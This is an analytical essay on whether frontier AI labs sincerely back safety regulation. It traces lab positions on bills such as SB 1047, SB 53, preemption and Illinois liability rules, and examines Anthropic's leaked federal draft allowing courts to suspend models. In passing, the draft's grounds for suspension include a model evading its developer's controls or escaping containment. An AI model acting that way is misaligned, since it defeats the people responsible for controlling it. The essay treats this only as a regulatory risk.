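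Even the sign of R is uncertain. Lansing argues that talking about safety is good publicity because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its safety stance could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", and President Trump has called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". If a lab loses 10 in reputation by backing a law instead of gaining 10, the profit-seeker would lose 12.75 by endorsing a doomed bill and the safety-motivated lab would lose 8.75. A lab that endorsed it anyway would have to value the reduced risk at more than 255. An endorsement could therefore reveal more about a lab's motives under a hostile government than under a friendly one. But the profit-seeker would still gain 20 from the entrenching law, so backing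 a law despite backlash doesn't prove that a lab is sincere when it has a lot to gain.

These gaps rule out precise estimates, but rough ones may be enough if they show that a law's net cost to a lab is many times any plausible gain in reputation.

### Does sincerity matter?

Some people think that asking about a lab's motives is a distraction, because a law has the same effects regardless of who asked for it or why. The subtitle of *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but urges readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. One can hold both views without deciding whether either company is sincere.

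Patell and Guest's mathematics offers some support for this view. In one version of their model, a state commits itself to restraint and faces a penalty if it breaks its word. When the penalty is larger than anything an aggressive state could gain by attacking, aggressive and peaceful states both make the commitment and keep it, so the rival never learns which kind it faces and doesn't need to. A testing law with large enough fines and inspectors who can detect violations would have the same effect on AI labs.

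This argument is close to decisive for a vote on a finished bill. It is weaker when legislators have to rely on information from a lab to judge a law's effects. They may need to know how long a test takes or whether a safeguard works, and often only the labs can say. A cynical lab has reason to slant its answers, so its motives affect how far legislators should trust those answers.

Motives also matter where a law leaves a lab some discretion. Under SB 53 each large developer writes its own safety framework, and a sincere lab will probably write a more demanding one than a lab that wants to do the minimum. Legislators could leave less to the labs' judgement by specifying the tests and having outsiders check the results. But detailed rules can go out of date quickly and produce the wasted compliance effort that Amodei complained about. A legislature may have to accept more of that waste when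 it can find out little about the labs' motives.

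## What have the labs supported and opposed?

Several years of positions reveal more about a lab than one endorsement does, because the bills differed in how much they would have burdened labs and how likely they were to pass. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he also wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and publish the results.

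### Licensing in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed documents showing that OpenAI had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), the company sent EU officials a seven-page paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself. The high-risk label would have imposed strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

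Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build general-purpose models. The builders are often the larger companies, so this would have moved costs from large firms to smaller ones.

Altman's testimony doesn't strictly contradict the paper, because GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems he wanted to license, and someone could reasonably think it harmless but its successors dangerous. But Altman asked for strict rules in Washington, where no licensing bill came close to passing, while his company asked for lenient ones in Brussels, where some law was almost certain. A profit-seeking lab would do the same in the signalling model above, and a sincere lab that disliked the EU's categories might too.

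Altman's support for licensing didn't last. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code mostly helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign, so signing was a smaller concession than it might seem.

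### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 made the labs take sides on a bill that had a real chance of becoming law. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May 2024. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing their models for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter.

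Trade groups opposed the bill more firmly than Google and Meta did. Google's registered position was "oppose unless amended" and Meta's was only "concerns". But a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include both companies, urged the governor to veto the bill and said there was "no fixing" it. A company can appear open to compromise while a trade group it helps to fund rejects compromise, although the group also has to satisfy its other members.

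Elon Musk, the head of xAI, was the exception among the big names, endorsing the bill days before the final vote. xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed a letter of support from employees of leading labs, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). xAI was then a newcomer well behind the leaders, so it had less to gain from entrenchment than Google or OpenAI. Musk was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, whose opposition to the bill may have made it more attractive to him. But in December 2025, xAI sued to overturn a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data.

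OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter dated 21 August 2024. It argued that the federal government should handle dangers such as biological weapons because they are matters of national security, and that companies might leave California (OpenAI, 2024). It pointed instead to three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. These would have backed the federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education, but none would have required OpenAI to test a model.

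Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks. It never claimed it couldn't do what the bill required.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic's position is the one people still argue about. In July 2024, the company told the chair of a key Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as written (Anthropic, 2024). It promised to support the bill if legislators adopted all of its amendments, but said it "may or may not" do so if they adopted only some.

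Anthropic's main request was to replace enforcement before a disaster with deterrence. Under the bill at the time, the state could sue a developer whose safety plan fell short of the required standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted each developer to decide what went into its plan. The state could act before a catastrophe only if one was imminent, or if a developer had failed to write a plan, hadn't followed its plan or had lied about it. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, including when a criminal had misused the model.

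Anthropic argued, much as Amodei still does, that nobody yet knew the best practices and that even its own safety policy had proved ambiguous when it first applied the policy to a product launch. That is a fair argument against detailed rules. But Shavell's objection to relying on liability applies here, because Anthropic in 2024 could not have paid the damages from a mass-casualty attack.

In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a version with significant amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The table shows what happened to six of Anthropic's requests in that version and in SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

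| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division, a new state office to set standards | Removed, but another agency got some of its powers | No such office |
| Little enforcement before harm occurs | Narrowed, though the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines, mainly for dishonesty and for missing or broken safety plans |
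| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Not granted | Granted |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | Not granted | Granted |
| No duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | Not granted | No such duty |
| Liability after a catastrophe tied to the quality of the safety plan | Included | Left out |

SB 53 therefore gave Anthropic nearly everything on this list that made the law lighter, but it left out the liability rule, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The company may not have wanted that omission, but it endorsed the bill.

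On the same day that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain of this and didn't ask him to sign. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, but it worried about mandatory audits and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, which it called a "vector for overreach".

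Anthropic also, in effect, answered OpenAI's main argument. It agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator, but doubted that Congress would act in time, because it thought serious misuse could be as little as one to three years away. Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by December 2026.

### Did Anthropic oppose the bill?

Lansing writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. The claim of opposition is roughly true of the July version of SB 1047, but by late August Anthropic cautiously favoured the bill.

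Amodei gave his own account on X on 7 December 2026, replying to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would keep its promises. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation as *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei says he concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all the large companies detested it. (Anthropic, with about 500 staff, didn't yet count as large.) He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments himself. He also tried to get other companies to soften their opposition, and thinks he nearly succeeded. After the August letter, he phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position.

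He also says he was attacked from both sides. One investor made what he describes as mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, while safety advocates criticised the company without, he thinks, understanding the politics. He believes the advocates pushed too strong a bill and turned it into a tribal fight on social media, and that this helped build the anti-regulation coalition of the next two years. He read public choice theory, the economics behind the charge of regulatory capture, and decided that capture is real in some industries but that critics' application of it to AI makes almost no sense, though he doesn't explain why in the post.

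Many advocates instead say that the bill was already moving through the legislature when the lab with the most credibility on safety asked for its main enforcement powers to be removed, and that the lab then offered only lukewarm support. They also wanted outsiders to judge a lab's safety plan. Kokotajlo told The Markup that companies shouldn't be trusted to follow their own procedures when money and power are at stake. As an example, he said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Wiener argued that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years.

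The letters support parts of both accounts. Anthropic predicted in July that a narrower bill would win broader support, and the bill did move towards its proposals. But Anthropic spent most of the July letter arguing that early enforcement was a bad idea, not that it couldn't pass. It would probably have wanted a weaker bill even if the original could have become law, so "the strongest version that could pass" describes only part of its aim.

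Amodei's theory of the veto is hard to test. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53 even though OpenAI opposed it, which suggests that one large company's opposition wasn't enough to stop a bill, but SB 53 also required much less of all the labs.

If Amodei thought the original bill was doomed, Anthropic could have pleased the safety community by praising it, at almost no risk. It didn't, which counts against the most cynical reading. However, the investor's threats suggest that praise might have hurt Anthropic's standing with the people who funded it.

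### Safety work as an argument against a law

Both labs used their voluntary safety work to argue for lighter rules. OpenAI cited its commitments to the White House, and Anthropic cited its safety policy as proof that flexible plans work. Yew and Judge warn about this use of safety work in *Anti-Regulatory AI*.

They also describe a tactic called avoidance, in which a company adopts a protective technique and then argues that an existing law no longer applies to it. For example, it might train on synthetic data and say that privacy law doesn't cover the result. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's argument about voluntary standards as one account of how capture might operate in AI, but note that such influence is difficult to trace.

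OpenAI's letter fits the description well because it offered voluntary commitments and federal bodies in place of a state duty. Anthropic's letter fits less well because Anthropic wanted a legal duty to have a plan and be honest about it, though it also wanted to keep the state from deciding what a good plan was. Safety work can also lead to binding rules, as it did when SB 53 turned the labs' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Legislators should therefore look at what a lab is asking for when it cites its tests.

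### SB 53 and RAISE

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said it still preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, a bill it had described more favorably to Governor Newsom a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* argued instead for nationally consistent rules. OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already worked with federal testers and had committed to the code, so it would have qualified without doing anything new. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it.

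The trade groups were again less supportive. The California State Assembly lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Legislators weakened the bill. Among other changes, they removed assessments of internal-use risks from the public reports and barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

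Amodei denies that Anthropic settled for a weak law in SB 53. He says the company had earlier written a stronger draft that contributed to the bill, and that Wiener had to compromise to get at least one other large AI company to take a neutral position. He says Anthropic then used SB 53 as a base to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. If Anthropic's draft becomes public, it will show how much more the company was willing to accept.

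New York's RAISE Act had less support in the industry. Groups representing Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it in 2025, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, criticised it. Anthropic's *Policy* page now lists RAISE among the laws it has "advocated for". Both can be true, because New York changed the act to resemble SB 53 before Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. But the page omits the earlier criticism, so a reader who relied on it would think Anthropic had been more consistent than it was.

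### Preemption

The labs disagreed most clearly over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws, combined with a voluntary partnership between the labs and the government. Meta also supported preemption, and Google wanted it alongside a light federal framework. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the House passed in May. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

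Anthropic opposed the ban, and Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. He says the company also put substantial resources into fighting each later attempt, and that this is partly why some government departments have been hostile to it. This position left Anthropic subject to every state law its rivals wanted to remove, so it is among the better evidence that the company will accept constraints. That evidence weakened in October 2026, when Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill turned out to contain broad preemption of state laws. Amodei concedes that the language went too far and says he hadn't read it.

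### Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444, an Illinois bill. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, as long as they hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic publicly opposed it and lobbied against it.

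This was a clearer test than most, because a shield from liability for mass deaths would have been worth as much to Anthropic as to OpenAI, and Anthropic tried to stop it. Its position matched its July 2024 letter, which relied on liability to make safety plans effective. OpenAI could argue that the shield would reward developers for publishing their safety policies and give them certainty, but a company that already publishes its policies would have given up very little for the protection.

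Anthropic lists SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted, among the laws it advocated for. Amodei calls it the strongest such law in the country and says the company played a key role in passing it. Because the House vote was unanimous, his claim about the company's role depends on what Anthropic did months earlier, while legislators were still working on the text.

A similar split followed in Massachusetts. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a state Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic was presumably the company in favour, since Amodei names Massachusetts as a state where it promoted a stronger law.

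### Money in elections

Labs and their executives also spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The table shows the situation in early 2026.

| Group | What it wants | Donors linked to labs | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national framework instead of state laws | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million in 2025 | $125 million raised in 2025, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as another leading donor |
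| American Technology Excellence Project and a California counterpart | State politicians friendly to the AI industry | Meta | About $65 million |
| Public First Action | Candidates who favour AI safeguards | Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. Brockman donated personally and OpenAI did not contribute, so it would be wrong to treat the group's aims as the company's official policy. But OpenAI's president was one of the largest funders of a campaign against state laws while his company was telling governors that it favoured sensible regulation.

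Anthropic's $20 million is too small to prove much about its sincerity. It equals about 0.03% of the company's annual revenue as of August 2026, and a lab that expected new rules to hurt its competitors would gladly have spent that much. The money Meta and OpenAI's president spent to stop state safety laws is more revealing, because they had little reason to oppose those laws if the main effect was to entrench the leading labs. They may have misjudged their interests, as R.J. Reynolds did over tobacco, but their spending suggests they expected the laws to be a burden.

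### The proposals of 2026

After three years of mostly resisting binding rules, the other leading labs moved closer to Anthropic in July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Amodei's plan with new ones from Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All three want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to dangerous systems.

Hassabis modelled his plan on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would fund the new body, and its reviews would begin as voluntary but could become a condition of selling in the market. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, as did Altman and Musk. They had little to lose by praising it, since the first stage would bind nobody. If the reviews became compulsory, the plan would constrain Google, but the companies under review would also help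 set the standards, a feature that accompanied entrenchment in earlier industries.

Altman modeled his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and would enforce its standards by controlling access to frontier models and markets. OpenAI could lose markets under this scheme, but nobody can deny it access to its own models, so the threat would put more pressure on countries and companies that depend on American labs.

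In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Alberto disputes that Anthropic moved first out of principle. He argues that the company used its Mythos model to frighten the White House into the voluntary review scheme of June 2026. The scheme resembles what Anthropic already does, and he expects buyers and investors to treat any lab that stays out as second-class. His point about buyers is plausible, but his account of a successful strategy is less convincing, because within days of Amodei's call for a stronger regulator, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

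In September, Governor Newsom asked a working group how to strengthen California's AI laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their latest letters to Newsom, both backed auditors working inside the labs. OpenAI also supported shutdown controls. Anthropic agreed that labs should be able to shut their models down quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdown could give false comfort.

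Only Anthropic proposed court orders against dangerous models. Under its proposal, evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a judge to stop a model's release, internal use or further development. Labs would pay auditors through a state fund, so that auditors would have less reason to please the labs they check. The proposal partly reverses Anthropic's earlier position. In 2024 the company called the attorney general's power to seek such orders a danger, although its July letter that year accepted early enforcement against imminent catastrophe.

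Amodei prefers a regulator whose decisions can be challenged in court to one that can block any model at will. He argues that having to justify its decisions to a judge would push an agency to develop a rigorous process, and that without this pressure it may end up approving too much. He admits that this looks like a company protecting itself. The argument has some force, but court review also puts the burden of proof on the government, and a judge may take weeks to understand a model that a lab wants to release the next day.

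### The positions compared

The table classifies the main positions by how each would have affected the lab that took it, regardless of motive. Defeating a proposed law counts as avoiding a constraint.

| Lab | Measure | Position | Effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-risk duties in the EU AI Act, 2022 | Against them for its general-purpose models | Avoided a constraint |
| OpenAI | Federal licensing, 2023 | For, then against by 2025 | Added a constraint, then avoided it |
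| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Against | Avoided a constraint |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Against in 2025; asked for a stricter version in 2026 | Avoided a constraint, then added one |
| OpenAI | Preemption, 2025 | For | Removed constraints |
| OpenAI | Illinois liability shield (SB 3444) | For | Removed a constraint |
| OpenAI | Altman's international forum, 2026 | For | Fell mainly on others |
| OpenAI | Shutdown controls and in-house auditors, October 2026 | For | Added a constraint |
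| Anthropic | SB 1047, July 2024 | For, if amended | Added a constraint, but a much weaker one than the bill's |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, August 2024 | Cautiously favourable | Added a constraint |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | For | Added a slight constraint, since it already published its policy |
| Anthropic | Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Against | Kept constraints in place |
| Anthropic | Illinois liability shield (SB 3444) | Against | Kept a constraint in place |
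| Anthropic | Illinois audits (SB 315) | For | Added a constraint |
| Anthropic | Power to block dangerous models, 2026 | For | Added a constraint, and perhaps a heavier one on open-weight rivals |
| Anthropic | Chip export controls and action against distillation | For | Fell mainly on others |
| Google | High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Wanted them on companies that deploy models | Fell mainly on others |
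| Google | SB 1047 | Against, unless amended | Avoided a constraint |
| Google | Preemption, 2025 | For, with a light federal framework | Removed constraints |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis's standards body, 2026 | For | Added a constraint only if reviews become compulsory |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Critical | Avoided a constraint |
| Meta | EU code of practice | Refused to sign | Avoided a voluntary constraint |
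| Meta | Preemption, 2025 | For | Removed constraints |
| Microsoft | High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Wanted them on companies that deploy models | Fell mainly on others |
| Microsoft | EU code of practice | Signed | Added a slight constraint |
| xAI | SB 1047 | For, through Musk | Added a constraint |
| xAI | EU code of practice | Signed the safety chapter only | Added a slight constraint |
| xAI | California's training-data law | Sued to overturn it | Removed a constraint |

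## What does Anthropic's leaked draft bill show?

Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill is a rare example of a lab's private requests becoming public. Politico reported on the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and anyone could read it online within days. Anthropic had published its framework for such a law in June, so readers could compare the draft with what the company had requested publicly.

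### The terms

The draft is 37 pages long and unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an empty findings section, three possible titles, and penalties left blank or in brackets. The text never mentions Anthropic, but the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

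The draft applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations and has a revenue test of $500 million. The biggest labs would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and let outside evaluators check their models every 180 days. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't have to meet any set standard. Labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

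To stop the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

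States would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but they would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

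Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million a day and a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest labs would have faced audits twice a year. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling.

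On 23 July the sponsors introduced the rules for frontier developers separately as the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The table compares Anthropic's draft with the company's own framework and the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Leaked draft, September | FRONTIER Act, July |
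|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10^25 operations, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Duties that rise with the developer's size |
| Evaluators | At least one "qualified" independent evaluator, who publishes a review | Registered evaluators who certify themselves, every 180 days | Independent auditors who must meet set requirements |
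| Blocking a model | Government can block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests | Commerce must convince a court that mass harm is imminent | Not among the duties in the sponsors' summary |
| Harm covered | Four named dangers | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from three dangers | The June version used the same figures to define what developers must assess |
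| State law | Gives way only to a federal law at least as strong as the framework | No state rules on disclosure, incidents or evaluation, and no state suspension of models over catastrophic risk | Also displaces the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |

The account of the sponsors' summary comes from Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The comparison of evaluators and preemption comes from Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

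The draft is closest to the framework on coverage, and this is the draft's best evidence that Anthropic was willing to bind itself. The company could have copied California's higher threshold, which most of its 2026 models fell below. That choice would have looked normal to outsiders, who didn't yet know where the models fell.

The draft departs furthest from the framework on blocking releases. Under the framework, the government could stop a model's release if it failed a test by giving expert help with a biological weapon. Under the draft, a judge might find no imminent risk because nobody could name an attacker who was about to use that help. The draft also doesn't make automated AI research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list, a ground for blocking, though Hashim credits it with addressing that danger in other provisions.

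The draft bill takes its figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California law, which uses them to decide which risks a developer must assess and disclose. The draft uses them to decide when a model can be blocked, so setting them too high would leave a dangerous model on sale, not just some risks unreported.

### What the safety advocates objected to

Hashim, who writes for the AI newsletter Transformer, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He credits it with better rules on security inside the labs and with ways of handling a model that escapes containment, but he thinks what it gives up is far more important.

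Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI complains first about the evaluators. He predicted that auditors who need no licence would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This seems right. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. Those agencies' fees also didn't depend on the rating, but an agency that was too strict could still lose the next job.

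Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it requires the judge to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on the market. This omission may matter less than he suggests, since the judge would weigh these harms only after hearing evidence of mass harm. A bigger obstacle to suspending a model is that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Federal judges know little about frontier models, and the lab's experts would dispute the government's in court.

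Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder to restrict a model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's request the same autumn that California let its judges halt dangerous models. Anthropic might have wanted states to have this power only until Congress acted, but in that case the federal replacement needed to be at least as strong.

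Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, objected that the rules couldn't adapt. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the system.

The draft probably shouldn't have preempted state law by the test Anthropic set itself in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company's promise that preemption would be "surgical". The draft improves on Illinois's audit law in some ways, with a lower compute threshold and evaluations twice as often. But it would have replaced auditors who must meet legal qualifications with auditors who vouch for themselves.

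### Anthropic's replies

Cimino answered the critics for Anthropic that weekend. Mowshowitz quotes much of the reply and argues with it point by point. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that some of the company's newer ideas weren't ready to put into law. He then addressed four criticisms.

On preemption, he said Anthropic still believed that Congress should override state safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard. The company would rewrite the draft to show that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He still wanted a single federal rule for publishing test results and reporting incidents, partly because some members of Congress won't vote for a bill that leaves states free to regulate. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.

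Cimino said a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails because those are ordinary dangers, where a regulator can weigh costs against benefits and correct a mistake later. He adds that under the workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified.

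Some invented numbers show how much the two dangers differ. If a model earns $20 billion a year, a 45-day suspension costs about $2.5 billion in sales. This overstates the cost to society, since customers can use another model. Against a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage, the suspension is worth it if the chance of disaster is above about one in 4,000, but a judge is unlikely to call a chance that small imminent. Against a cyberattack that would do $1 billion of damage, the suspension costs more than it saves even if the attack is certain. A single standard of proof suits the cyberattack much better than the pandemic.

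Cimino's third point was that the harm threshold came straight from California law, didn't excuse companies from liability, and was probably due for review. Mowshowitz accepts that such thresholds were always a compromise with industry, but says the Hugging Face attack has changed what safety advocates can ask for. Cimino's fourth point was about updating the rules, and Hashim reports that Cimino suggested later proposals would address some of the bill's other problems.

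Cimino also said that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. The conflict matters because Commerce used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If Cimino is right, the draft wouldn't have protected Anthropic from the order that critics think it was written to prevent.

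In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. Anthropic had made the language look like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He said he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to get a law passed, for which he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He had told his staff to go ahead so that Anthropic would do more than posture with its framework, and he saw the result as one part of a long process in which many legislators would write many pieces.

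This is believable, given the blanks, but it doesn't fit well with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. An office that received the draft would reasonably have assumed it was what Anthropic wanted. If a lab partly justifies building dangerous technology by its influence over the law, its chief executive should read the bills it hands out.

### Would courts make the regulator stricter?

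Amodei's most interesting defence is that a bill that sounds lenient can be strict in practice, because an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge has to be more rigorous than one that can block any model at will.

The draft would require Commerce to give reasons for blocking a model but not for letting one through. An official who feared losing in court could avoid the risk by doing nothing, which is the opposite of the effect Amodei predicts. His argument would fit a law that made the agency publish its reasons for clearing each model, or that let outsiders challenge a decision not to act.

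Chemical regulation, one of Cimino's own comparisons, is a discouraging precedent. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos after ten years of work. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The agency then all but stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under the law it had used, until Congress rewrote that law in 2016. Having to satisfy a demanding court made the agency more careful but also much less willing to act.

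But Anthropic has good reason to fear officials who don't have to explain themselves. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the June crackdown on Anthropic's models to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk to retaliate for the company's public criticism, not because of a credible threat.

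These cases suggest that discretion makes officials arbitrary rather than lenient. But the August ruling shows that a court can protect a company after the government has acted. That supports the arrangement Mowshowitz prefers, in which officials could stop a model at once under a formal procedure and the lab could quickly challenge the decision.

If the government suspends first and holds the hearing later, a wrongful suspension could ruin a challenger that is short of cash before it is heard. He doesn't discuss this risk. One answer would be an emergency order that lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. The government could still act quickly, and a small company would know how long it had to hold out before the order lapsed or went to a judge.

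### Too weak or too strong?

Safety advocates say that Anthropic wrote weak rules to protect itself, which is nearly the reverse of David Sacks's charge that it wants strict rules that only it can easily meet. In Mowshowitz's version of the advocates' charge, Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government that can't enforce rules against anyone.

Commercial self-interest might explain both. A company that cared only about its business might want a law that was cheap to obey, hard for officials to use against it, and uniform across the country. That motive explains most of the draft. The draft doesn't fit a plan to crush rivals, because cheap audits and hard-to-get court orders would help a challenger at least as much as Anthropic. They would also help developers of open-weight models, who depend most on officials not blocking a release. Sacks could reply that the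 draft was only a first step towards heavier rules. But if weak and strong rules both count as evidence of the same plan, nothing Anthropic proposed could count as evidence against it.

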